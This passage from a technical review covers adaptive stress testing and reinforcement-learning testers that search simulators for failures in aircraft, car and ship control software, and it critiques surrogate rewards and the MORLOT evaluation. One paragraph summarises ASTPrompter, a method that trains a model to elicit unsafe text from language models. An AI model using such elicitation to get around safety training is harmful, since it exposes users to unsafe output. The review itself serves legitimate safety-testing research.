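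Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a distribution that made conflicts likely, and gave the tester 2,000 runs on each. It found near mid-air collisions from 18 of the starting positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per position, it found them from 25 out of 100. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, with equal computing time on the same laptop, the tree search found more failures as its time increased, while random sampling found none. When the search found no failure, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether it had missed one or none was possible from that starting position.

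The tester's reward, however, added a distance term to the basic AST reward. It penalized each safe run by the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, so closer passes scored better. Lee and colleagues include this term in their description of the experiment, although Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer list the study as using no such guidance. The comparison with random sampling therefore measures the combined effect of the tree search and the distance term. It is strong evidence that guided search beats random sampling on this problem, but it provides no evidence that a tester could have done so with a reward that arrived only at failure.

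In one type of failure the tester found, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot began to climb from below the aircraft he was supposed to climb above. In some cases with three aircraft, each received contradictory coordination messages from the other two, and all three got the same instruction. The developers already knew about this problem, which is some evidence that the tester finds real ones.

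Many of the other failures depended on pilot behaviour that Lee and colleagues considered very unusual, such as manoeuvring hard against the instruction and then complying. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that would make a sudden blunder less likely. A search for the most probable failure can only rank failures by the probabilities in its model, and this model gave some of them too high a probability.

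### Testing one system against another

When a developer replaces an old system with a new one, the most useful failures are those that the new system causes and the old one would have avoided. An engineer could run AST on the new system and replay each failure on the old one, but much of the search might go into encounters that defeat both. Lee and colleagues' differential AST runs two simulators side by side with the same random seeds, one containing the new system and one the old. Its reward is

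$$R = R_E\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{new fails}\} - d_1\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{new ends safely}\} - R_E\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{old fails}\} + d_2\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{old ends safely}\} + \log \rho_1 + \log \rho_2 .$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus for a failure, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the closest distances in the two simulations, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the probabilities of the current step in each. (These $\rho$'s are unrelated to Liu and Feng's.) The tester receives the failure and distance terms when a simulation ends, and the logarithms at each step before that. It scores highest when the aircraft nearly collide under the new system and stay far apart under the old one.

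Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 ended in a near mid-air collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When they reversed the roles of the two systems, 39 runs did so under TCAS but not under ACAS X.

Several of these runs came from the same encounter, so the counts of distinct starting positions, 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, are probably a better guide. Neither count is a failure rate, because the tester was deliberately searching for failures. The counts are consistent with large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced near mid-air collisions by 17% to 54%.

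The individual cases are more useful to a designer than the totals, because an average safety figure would hide them. In one case, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS prevented the near collision by alerting both pilots earlier than ACAS X did. ACAS X alerts later by design, which spares pilots many unnecessary warnings, but the search found encounters where the later alert did not prevent a near collision. In another case, TCAS issued its instructions late and then reversed them, and the pilots' delayed reactions made the aircraft cross in altitude three times.

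### The first driving study

Koren and colleagues applied AST to cars in the crosswalk scene and replaced the tree search with a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. They tried three versions: one pedestrian starting two metres from the centre of the car's lane, one starting four metres away, and a pair crossing from opposite sides. Their reward again had a distance term. It subtracted 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end. For the learned tester, the likelihood terms totalled less than 100 points over a whole run, so early in training, differences in reward came almost entirely from the distance.

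Both methods found collisions in all three versions. Koren and colleagues report that the learned tester needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. Their figures support this for the two-metre start (800,000 steps against 491 million) and for the pair of pedestrians (1 million against 1.61 billion), but for the four-metre start the learned tester needed 43% as many steps (800,000 against 1.85 million).

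The tree-search totals are also a hundred times the average for a single search, because Koren and colleagues wanted to allow for the method's variability. From the four-metre start, a single search took about 18,500 steps on average to find its first collision. The learned tester's total covers the steps it took to settle on a likely collision, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the single-search average makes the learned tester's advantage look much less clear-cut.

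They also report that the learned tester found collisions that were more likely, but this result depends on how they measured likelihood. Instead of the log-probability, they used $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is a disturbance's distance from the average disturbance, scaled by the natural spread. Under a bell curve, the log-probability falls by $M^2/2$, so ten disturbances of size 1 lower it by 5 in total, while a single disturbance of size 10 lowers it by 50. Under the study's formula, the ten small disturbances lower the reward by 6.9 and the large one lowers it by 2.4. The reward can therefore rank one large disturbance above a far more probable series of small ones.

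The researchers learned less from the collisions than one would expect from the totals. They blamed the pedestrian in the two-metre version and in the version with two people. Only the four-metre version showed that the car ignores people still on the kerb, and a handful of random runs would have shown the same thing, because average disturbances already cause a collision in that version. For the other two versions, Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible as failures.

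### Ships and language models

Researchers still use the same reward structure and add guidance to it. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, November 2026) describes a tester that steers two vessels to cause a collision with a third, which has collision-avoidance software. If there is no collision, the tester receives a larger penalty the further apart the ships end up. During the run, it also receives a reward for steering an interception course and a penalty for sharp turns. The turning penalty replaces the likelihood term, but it measures how smoothly a ship moves, which is only loosely related to how probable its behaviour is.

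An earlier version of the method, with one hostile ship, found only near-collisions. The new version, using the best of three learning algorithms, caused collisions in about 67% of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on, averaged over five training runs. Each run took roughly five to six days. In some of the situations without a collision, the hostile ships were too slow or too far away to reach their target.

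The tester also did worse against software it had not trained against. When Sitorus and colleagues made the ship under test avoid others by turning left instead of right, one trained tester's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. Another 10 million training steps, with both versions of the software, raised it to 55%.

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends AST to language models. It defines a failure as unsafe text and a likely disturbance as a prompt that the model under test might well have written itself. A safety classifier scores every reply between zero and one, so the tester gets a graded signal from attempts that fall short of a clear failure. Starting from harmless online conversations, the tester drew unsafe replies from one model 39% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the best rival method, and its prompts were only slightly less natural than the model's ordinary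 output. Training a small model with such conversations as negative examples roughly halved the unsafety scores of its replies. The models tested had not been through the usual safety training. The study also relied on a single classifier that scores the text without its social setting, so the tester may have learned that classifier's mistakes along with the models' weaknesses.

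## Can a surrogate reward replace the missing one, and when does it mislead?

The testers that found failures in aircraft, car and ship software did not have to cause a failure before they earned a useful reward. Engineers also gave them credit for getting close. This kind of credit is a surrogate reward, a quantity that the simulator can supply on every run or at every step and that stands in for the rare failure signal. (A surrogate model is something else, a learned predictor that takes the place of some simulator runs.)

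Corso and colleagues state the minimum that such a quantity must satisfy. They write it as a cost $c(\mathbf{x})$ for the tester to reduce, with a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$c(\mathbf{x}) < \epsilon \iff f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi .$$

This condition constrains the cost only at the border between safe runs and failures. It allows any ordering among safe runs, where an untrained tester spends nearly all its time. A cost of one for every safe run and zero for every failure meets the condition but gives no guidance. A cost that falls as the tester moves away from the only scenarios that end in a crash also meets it, and leads the tester away from failures.

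### Miss distance and headway

For collisions, the usual surrogate is miss distance, the smallest gap during a run between the system under test and whatever it must not hit. It is easy to compute and ranks a near miss above an uneventful crossing, but it leaves out speed. In one run, the car at the crosswalk might brake in good time and stop half a metre from the pedestrian. In another, it might pass a metre behind her at 25 miles per hour without slowing. Miss distance ranks the first run as closer to a collision, even though the car behaved well in that run and would have hit her in the second if she had set out a second later.

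Time headway takes some account of speed. It is the gap between two cars divided by the speed of the one behind, so a car doing 30 metres per second with 60 metres of clear road has a headway of two seconds. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, trained a tester to drive the car in front on a straight highway and gave it the reward

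$$r_t = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\, 100\right)$$

at every step, where $t_h$ is the headway in seconds. The tester earns 0.5 per step at a headway of two seconds, 2 at half a second, and 100 at a hundredth of a second or less. Limits on its speed and acceleration kept its driving plausible.

The systems under test were two neural networks meant to stay two seconds behind the car in front. One had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. In 50,000 runs against each, the tester caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation-trained network and 16 with the reinforcement-trained one. It also exposed a fault in the imitation-trained network, which keeps accelerating while its headway is above two seconds, even if the car in front is already slowing down.

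Neither network had crashed in ten hours of tests with hand-designed manoeuvres. The imitation-trained one had looked safer, since its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, while the other's fell to 1.11. Headway was therefore useful as a reward for the tester, but the lowest headway in ordinary tests poorly predicted which network would withstand attack.

Those ten hours are not a fair comparison for the tester, however, because it needed between 245 and 1,031 runs on average, depending on the speed limits, to cause its first collision with the imitation-trained network. At five minutes per run, that is about 20 to 86 hours of simulated driving. Kuutti and colleagues did not compare the tester with random braking over the same period, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed.

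Rewarding closeness at every step can also teach the tester to keep a small gap instead of causing a crash. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a steady headway of $h$ seconds is worth about $100/h$ points in total. If the tester could keep the other car one second behind it, it would earn 100 points without a crash, the same as one step at the maximum reward. Here both networks acted to restore a two-second headway, which is worth only 50 points in total, so the incentive to cause a collision was stronger. It would have been weaker with a system that tolerated smaller gaps.

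### Robustness and unequal scales

Some safety rules involve several quantities or the order of events, so a single distance cannot capture them. Engineers often write these rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. A rule's robustness is a number that is positive when a run satisfies the rule and negative when a run violates it, and its size measures the margin by which the run does so.

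Engineers compute it from the innermost part of the formula outwards. A comparison such as $d > 500$ becomes its margin, $d - 500$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Take the earlier rule against near mid-air collisions, with its limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which two aircraft must not breach together. Write $d_h$ and $d_v$ for the two separations. The forbidden situation has the value $\min(500 - d_h,\ 100 - d_v)$. "Not" turns this into $\max(d_h - 500,\ d_v - 100)$, and "always" takes the minimum over the run:

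$$\rho = \min_t \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

Suppose a run reaches its lowest value when the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 120 feet apart vertically. The larger of −50 and 20 is 20, so the run is safe by 20 feet. If the vertical separation at that moment were 90 feet instead, the larger of −50 and −10 would be −10, and the run would violate the rule.

Both margins are in feet, but aircraft can lose horizontal separation much faster than vertical separation. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 520 feet apart also have a robustness of 20. If they are airliners flying towards each other, they will lose those 20 feet in about a fiftieth of a second.

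The difference in scale causes more trouble when the aircraft are further apart. Suppose they pass 1,500 feet apart horizontally. With a height difference of 1,000 feet, the robustness is $\max(1000, 900) = 1000$. With a height difference of 50 feet, it is still $\max(1000, -50) = 1000$. The tester therefore gets no reward for bringing the aircraft to nearly the same height, although a violation requires it. Corso and colleagues describe the general problem that variables with larger values dominate the robustness.

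Dividing each separation by its own limit helps:

$$\rho' = \min_t \max\left(\frac{d_h(t)}{500} - 1,\; \frac{d_v(t)}{100} - 1\right).$$

The sign stays the same, so the same runs count as failures, but the two passes now score 2 and 9. The correction is only partial because taking the maximum discards the smaller margin. At a horizontal separation of 1,500 feet, every height difference up to 300 feet still scores 2.

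This rule has two natural limits to divide by, but Corso and colleagues point out that normalising generally requires the range of each variable, which engineers may not know in advance. They also describe a method that computes a separate robustness value for each variable. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options works best, then chooses which value to reduce next.

Robustness is also harder to use for a tester that learns step by step, because the exact robustness value may not be known until the run ends. Algorithms can calculate upper and lower bounds on it while the run is still going, which gives the tester some earlier guidance.

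A surrogate can also ease the conflict between closeness and likelihood in adaptive stress testing. One cost that Corso and colleagues give for finding the most likely failure is

$$c'(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} c(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if the run is safe} \\ -p(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

Probability has no effect until the tester finds a failure, so it cannot steer the tester back towards ordinary disturbances. After that, the tester looks for more probable failures. Another version subtracts $\lambda p(\mathbf{x})$ from the cost of every run. It may be easier to optimise, but the engineer has to choose the weight $\lambda$, and a large weight again steers the tester towards ordinary disturbances.

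### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a surrogate to the reward for failure can change which behaviour scores best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts the case of a program that received a bonus for progress towards its destination while learning to ride a simulated bicycle. It learned to ride in circles, because it earned points while approaching and lost none while moving away.

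Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. The engineer chooses any function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the additional reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Their theorem states that the best policies under the new reward are exactly the best policies under the old one. The reason is that nearly everything cancels when the bonuses are added up over a run of $T$ steps:

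$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's score changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Without discounting, a bicycle that rides in a circle returns to the same potential and gains no net shaping reward.

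Ng and colleagues also proved that an engineer who knows nothing else about the environment needs to use this form. Any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy look best in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

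The theorem doesn't cover a plain distance bonus. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains that a direct bonus rewards the current value of a measure at each step, while a potential-based one rewards improvement. Suppose the pedestrian starts ten metres from the car, and the tester earns $1/d$ points at each step, where $d$ is the distance in metres. Keeping the pedestrian two metres away for 40 steps earns 20 points. Closing the gap by a metre per step until they collide earns about 2.9 points, plus the reward for the collision. If that reward is below 17, the tester scores higher by avoiding a collision.

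With $\Phi = -d$ and no discounting, both runs earn ten points from shaping, so their totals differ only by the collision reward. But two safe runs from the same start also get the same total from shaping, even if only one is a near miss. An algorithm that compares the totals of whole runs therefore learns nothing new from a batch of safe runs. Shaping can still help an algorithm that learns from individual steps, because moving closer to the car earns points immediately.

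Making a near miss score higher than an uneventful run requires a different kind of bonus, such as the distance penalty in Koren and colleagues' crosswalk study. The penalty applied only at the end of a run without a collision, and every collision still scored higher than every safe run. It could still mislead the search, but it could not make a safe run the highest-scoring one where a collision was possible. With a bonus for every step spent near the car, a safe run could score highest.

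### Dividing one late reward among several cars

A tester can also use distance to divide a reward it has already earned. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) presents FailMaker, which trains one or more cars to make a rule-based driver fail. At the end of each run, the only feedback on the driver is whether it failed. Each opposing car also has a personal reward for reaching its destination quickly and staying on course, which discourages it from simply ramming the driver.

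After a failure, FailMaker identifies which cars contributed by rerunning the simulation with fewer of them. If the driver fails with only one opposing car on the road, that car is a contributor. FailMaker then tries the remaining cars in pairs and, if necessary, in larger groups. Ten cars can require up to 10 single reruns and 45 paired ones. Wachi keeps the groups small, arguing that most accidents involve only a few cars.

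The car that contributed most gets one point of reward, which FailMaker spreads over its actions according to how close it was to the driver:

$$\bar{r}_t = \frac{g_t}{\sum_{\tau} g_\tau}, \qquad g_t = e^{-\beta d_t}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward favours close positions. If $\beta$ is 2 and a run has three steps at distances 3, 2 and 1, those steps receive 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7% of the point. Other contributors receive rewards based on their own distances, but cars that caused a failure only as part of a group receive less.

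FailMaker also keeps a separate store of runs in which the driver failed. It can then train on these failures at a higher rate than they occur, so that safe runs do not dominate the training data.

Wachi tried the method in a three-dimensional driving simulator, where a failure meant an accident or a very late arrival. With one opposing car that pursued only its own goals, the driver failed in 3.4% of runs. Also rewarding that car for the driver's failures, but only at the end of each run, raised this to 5.4%. Dividing the reward over time raised it to 42.3%, and the full method reached 78.1%, while the opposing car itself failed in only 2.8% of runs. An opposing car with no reward for its own goals made the driver fail in 98% of runs, but did so by crashing into it.

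The gain from each component is less certain. With a single opposing car, the search for contributors had no other car to rule out, yet adding it raised the failure rate from 42.3% to 65.6%. Some of that difference may come from variation between training runs.

A car in FailMaker is rewarded for staying close to the driver only if the driver fails. But the method needs some failures to learn from. The driver failed about once in every 30 runs even in ordinary traffic. If it had failed once in 100,000, there would have been almost no rewards to divide among the cars.

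### MORLOT's apparent win over random testing

It can be hard to tell whether a surrogate reward is working, as a tester called MORLOT shows. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) used it to test TransFuser, a neural network that drives using a camera and laser sensors. TransFuser was then the highest-ranked publicly available system on the leaderboard of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

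The test routes were a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. MORLOT controlled the vehicle in front, a pedestrian, the weather and the lighting. At each step it chose one of 17 actions, most of them small changes such as raising the other vehicle's throttle by 0.1. It looked for violations of six requirements at once: TransFuser had to stay in its lane, obey traffic lights, reach its destination in time, and avoid hitting vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects.

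For every requirement except the one on traffic lights, the reward was $1/d$, where $d$ measured the distance from a violation, and 1,000,000 once a violation occurred. MORLOT learned from these rewards by Q-learning, which keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm updates it:

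$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. MORLOT had a separate table for each requirement. At each step, it used the table for the requirement that had just produced the highest reward among those that had not yet been violated.

Ul Haq and colleagues ran each method ten times on each route, for four hours per run. They reported that MORLOT violated significantly more of the requirements than random testing did. The difference was greatest for collisions with the vehicle in front. Random testing caused none in 30 runs, while MORLOT caused at least one in all ten runs on both the straight road and the left turn, and in two of the ten on the right turn.

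Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that the program had counted the two methods' collisions differently. The published code included a setting, at first undocumented, that controlled how it detected violations. By default, it used the simulator's sensors at every step to detect MORLOT's violations, but used only the calculated distances between objects for random testing. In most of the collisions that the sensors detected, the calculated distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the program missed some of the collisions that random testing had caused.

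The calculated distance did not cross its threshold when a collision occurred, so it failed even the minimum condition for a surrogate. MORLOT's code avoided this problem by setting the distance to the threshold whenever the sensors detected a violation.

Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and both versions of random testing 20 times on each route, again for four hours at a time. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

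| Route | MORLOT | Random testing with sensors | Random testing with distances only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When the program counted violations with sensors, random testing found about as many as MORLOT, and the two did not differ significantly in how many of the six requirements they violated. When it used only distances, random testing did much worse than MORLOT, which reproduced the original result. MORLOT's reported advantage therefore came from the counting method.

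### Why MORLOT did not learn

One cause was MORLOT's table, which described each state with 19 numbers, including positions, speeds and weather. Ul Haq and colleagues' paper describes rounding these numbers and dividing the road into a grid, but Giamattei and colleagues found that the code joined the continuous values into a single label. A tiny difference in one number could therefore create a new state. The table grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, which suggests that MORLOT rarely saw the same state twice.

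Q-learning needs to visit states repeatedly to pass information back from a collision to the actions that led to it. If the next state is always new, its row in the Q-table contains no experience, so the update has nothing to pass back. The tester also has no basis for choosing an action in a state it has never seen. Rounding alone might not have solved this, because nineteen variables with only ten values each have $10^{19}$ combinations, and four hours allowed for only about 48 simulations of average length.

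The rewards also caused problems. The traffic-light reward was sparse, and the reward for missing the destination started high and fell as TransFuser drove along the route, largely regardless of what MORLOT did.

The reward was particularly misleading for collisions with fixed objects, because a car on an ordinary street often passes close to signs and traffic lights without being about to hit them. The reward for violating this requirement averaged 6.8 per step, the third highest of the five distance-based rewards, yet neither MORLOT nor random testing caused a single such collision. Once MORLOT had violated the easier requirements, the high reward made it waste the rest of its time on this one.

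### Getting closer without a collision

To give reinforcement learning a better chance, Giamattei and colleagues then kept only the requirement to avoid the vehicle in front and replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN is a neural network that estimates the value of each action and can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. They left the distance reward unchanged. They also ran the table-based version on this single requirement, but it still did no better than random testing, so simplifying the task was not enough to improve on it.

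The DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn. On the straight road, it found its first collision about an hour earlier on average. But on the left turn, it caused significantly fewer collisions than random testing, even though it learned to increase the surrogate reward by steadily reducing the average distance between the two vehicles.

The recorded collisions help explain this. On all three routes, TransFuser failed when a stopped vehicle ahead partly blocked its lane. In most cases, that vehicle had hit an obstacle, leaving its tail in the lane. On the straight road and the right turn, the obstacles were on the right, and the steering that brought the vehicle closer to TransFuser also sent it into them.

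On the left turn, the first obstacle was straight ahead of the starting point. Random testing often hit it because the vehicle tended to keep going straight. Only four of the 17 actions affected the vehicle's throttle or steering, and random left and right steering tended to cancel out. The DQN steered to get closer to TransFuser, so it tended to miss the obstacle.

Even the two successes are mixed evidence for the distance reward. On the straight road, the average distance changed in much the same way for the DQN, the table-based version and random testing, although the DQN caused more collisions. Giamattei and colleagues suggest that the large reward for a collision may explain the extra collisions. The right turn was the only scenario where collisions became more frequent as the distance fell.

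It may seem odd that a reward of a million points did not outweigh the small rewards for closeness. Discounting is one possible reason. The original MORLOT study used a discount factor of 0.9, which makes a collision 100 steps away worth only

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.9^{100} \approx 27$$

points now. In the replication, MORLOT's reward for closeness to the vehicle in front averaged 12.1 points per step. If that continued indefinitely, it would be worth 121 points. Giving it up for a collision is therefore not worthwhile if the collision is 86 or more steps away. The DQN may have used a different discount factor, but any factor below one reduces the value of a distant collision.

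A surrogate reward helps only where it rises along paths that end in failure. On the right turn, getting closer led the vehicle into an obstacle and then caused a collision with TransFuser. On the left turn, it led the vehicle away from the obstacle that would have caused a collision. Giamattei and colleagues suggest replacing distance with an estimated probability of collision, which would also account for speeds and positions. They also suggest holding each action for several steps, or letting the tester choose whole manoeuvres such as a lane change, so that the effect of a decision appears sooner.

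These changes might help, but a collision probability could mislead the tester in the same way if it did not reflect how a blocked lane causes TransFuser to fail. An engineer can test for this by checking whether the surrogate rises in the steps before known failures and rises less in safe runs from the same starting point. Random testing of the left turn caused about nine collisions with the other vehicle every four hours, which is plenty for this check. If a system has never failed in testing, the engineer has to guess which measure will lead the tester to a failure, or instead reward the tester for reaching unfamiliar situations.

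## Can a tester find failures by exploring, then learn from them?

When nobody knows which measure would guide a tester toward a failure, the tester can save the situations it has reached and explore again from the less familiar ones. Ecoffet and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm called Go-Explore. It set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must complete several tasks that earn no points before reaching the next level. Random play may never complete these tasks in the right order, so ordinary reinforcement learning stalls, as it does when a tester earns a reward only for collisions.

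Koren and Kochenderfer adapted Go-Explore to adaptive stress testing (AST). They kept the AST reward, which favours likely disturbances and penalises every safe run, and removed the distance term that had guided earlier testers.

### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore keeps a pool of points it has reached, called cells, and stores the list of disturbances that led to each one. It picks a cell, restarts the simulator, replays the stored disturbances to get back to the cell, and then tries random disturbances until the run ends. It adds any new cells it reaches to the pool. If the run reaches a known cell with a better score or in fewer steps, the new version replaces the old one.

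Suppose a collision requires two lucky choices, one in each half of the run, and each has a one in a thousand chance. Random testing would need about a million runs. A tester that saved the halfway point after the first lucky choice could find the second in about another thousand runs, if it always returned to that point. In practice it would need more, because it would have to divide its runs among all its saved points without any way to tell which one could lead to the collision.

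In the video game, a cell stands for a compressed version of the game's state. A black-box tester cannot see the simulator's state, so Koren and Kochenderfer label each cell with only the time step and the rounded disturbance at that step. This crude label puts two crossings in the same cell if the pedestrian accelerates in about the same way, with about the same sensor errors, at step 30, even if she is in front of the car in one and still on the kerb in the other. The pool keeps the crossing with the better score. Before the tester has found a failure, a better score mostly reflects more ordinary disturbances, so the pool can lose the more dangerous crossing.

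The tester picks cells at random, with odds that depend on how well runs through a cell have scored and on how familiar the cell is. Leaving out a negligible constant, the familiarity factor is

$$1 + \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{chosen}} + 0.001}} + \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n_{\text{seen}} + 0.001}},$$

where $n_{\text{chosen}}$ counts how often the tester has started from the cell and $n_{\text{seen}}$ how often it has passed through. A cell that it has seen once and never chosen gets a factor of about 4.5. After one choice the factor drops to 1.4, and after a hundred choices and a hundred visits it is 1.04. In effect, the rule gives each new cell an early try and then treats most cells alike.

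### The crosswalk without a distance term

Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with Monte Carlo tree search and with a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. In the easy version of the crosswalk, the reward included the distance term and the pedestrian started four metres from the centre of the car's lane. All three testers quickly found collisions. The medium version removed the distance term and started the pedestrian six metres from the centre. The neural network found no collision in 100 rounds of training, but the other two testers still did. The hard version divided the same five seconds into 100 steps instead of 50, and only Go-Explore found a collision.

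This is good evidence that a tester can find failures without a distance reward. It is weaker evidence about why the neural network failed, because starting further away also made a collision harder to cause, and no version combined the six-metre start with the distance term.

The study also lacks a random baseline. Go-Explore and tree search drew their random disturbances evenly from the permitted range, which makes extreme disturbances far more common than they are under the bell curve that defines likelihood. Some of the two methods' success may come from this sampling alone.

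Finer time steps make random exploration harder because independent random actions tend to cancel out. If a pedestrian's acceleration is chosen at random at each step, the spread in her speed after five seconds is proportional to the square root of the step length. Halving the step cuts the spread by 29%, so she enters the car's path in fewer runs. Go-Explore can keep an unusual speed or position once it has reached one, because it returns to saved points.

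Go-Explore was worse at finding probable failures. Of the three testers in the easy version, the neural network found the most probable collisions and Go-Explore found the least probable. In the medium version, the collisions that tree search found were more probable than Go-Explore's.

### Learning backwards from one failure

Go-Explore's second phase trains a policy with the best run from the first phase as its demonstration. It uses the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen developed to learn Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. Training starts near the end of the demonstration, only a few steps from success. Once the policy scores as well as the demonstration from there, the starting point moves back a little, and this repeats until the policy can succeed from the beginning.

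Suppose a collision requires five choices in a row, each with a one in ten chance of being made at random. A random run from the start succeeds once in 100,000 tries, but a run from just before the last choice succeeds once in ten. When the policy has learned that choice, training starts just before the fourth, and about one try in ten succeeds again. The reward is still sparse, but the policy reaches it much more often than it would from the start.

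The tester has in effect made its own demonstration. The failure involves the current version of the system under test, so it avoids the problems of crash records that show human drivers or outdated software. The demonstration mainly supplies starting points. The policy earns the AST reward, so it can depart from the recorded disturbances to find a more probable failure.

For that reason, Koren and Kochenderfer used the backward algorithm to improve failures from all three testers. They trained for a small, fixed number of rounds at each starting point instead of waiting for the policy to match the demonstration. The failures became more likely in every case. In the easy version, the improved collisions from tree search and the neural network came close to the best possible score, but Go-Explore's improved collisions were still less likely than those the neural network had found by itself.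 The second phase used batches ten times as large as the first, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

A demonstration can also come from a different simulator. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first searched for a collision in a simplified simulator that needs little compute. They then ran the backward algorithm in a more detailed simulator, using that collision as the demonstration.

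The two simulators may disagree, so the demonstration that ends in a collision in the simpler one may end safely in the detailed one. Training starts ten steps before the end of the demonstration, and the starting point moves back four steps whenever a batch contains a failure. If a set number of rounds produces no failure, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the tester rejects the collision as an artefact of the simpler simulator. Early training runs are short, so the tester can often do this with little computation.

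Koren and colleagues tried this at the crosswalk with four differences between the simulators. In the first three, the simpler simulator used longer time steps, rounded every quantity to one decimal place, or left out the filter that smooths the car's measurements of the pedestrian. In the fourth, the detailed simulator added a simulated laser scanner and a perception system that built a map from its readings. The table gives the number of simulator steps before the first failure. A "new" policy learned from scratch in the detailed simulator, while a "loaded" one started with what it had learned in the simpler simulator.

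| Difference | Detailed simulator only | Backward algorithm, new policy | Backward algorithm, loaded policy | Extra steps in cheap simulator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Rounding | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| Filter | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The savings in the detailed simulator are large, but they don't account for the steps in the faster simulator, shown in the last column. With a new policy, the filter case saves 26,200 detailed steps but adds 112,000 fast ones, so the method saves time only if a detailed step takes more than 4.3 times as long as a fast one. In the rounding case, the threshold is 1.7 times. In the perception case, the method would save time even if both kinds of step took equally long. The study reports a single count for each entry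 and no spread across repeated training runs, so small differences between entries may not be meaningful.

A policy loaded from the faster simulator can also find no failure where a new policy finds one. Koren and colleagues saw this in several other cases, and they suggest that training in the faster simulator had already narrowed the range of disturbances the policy would try. They recommend trying the loaded policy first and training a new one if it finds no failure. In the perception case, loading was impossible because the tester controlled a different set of numbers in each simulator.

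The same method found a failure in DriveSim, a detailed simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, after 4,060 steps and 10 hours. At that speed, about nine seconds per step, the 44,800 steps in the first row of the table would take more than four days. The preparation took 265,450 steps in the faster simulator. Koren and colleagues didn't run a search that used DriveSim alone, so the trial shows that the method works there but not how much time it saves. The simple rule-based model from the earlier crosswalk studies still drove the car.

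Starting from failures found in a low-fidelity simulator also biases the search. A fault in the perception software, for example, may not appear in a simulator that gives the car perfect measurements. Koren and colleagues accept this bias when the aim is to find one likely failure, but warn that it could badly distort an estimate of the total failure probability.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) deals with this bias by choosing a simulator for each scenario. It first runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict when the two will agree on whether the car fails. During the search, a scenario goes to the simulator that needs less compute if the classifier confidently predicts agreement, and to the detailed one otherwise. On two driving systems that also run on research vehicles, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures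 as a search that used only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator.

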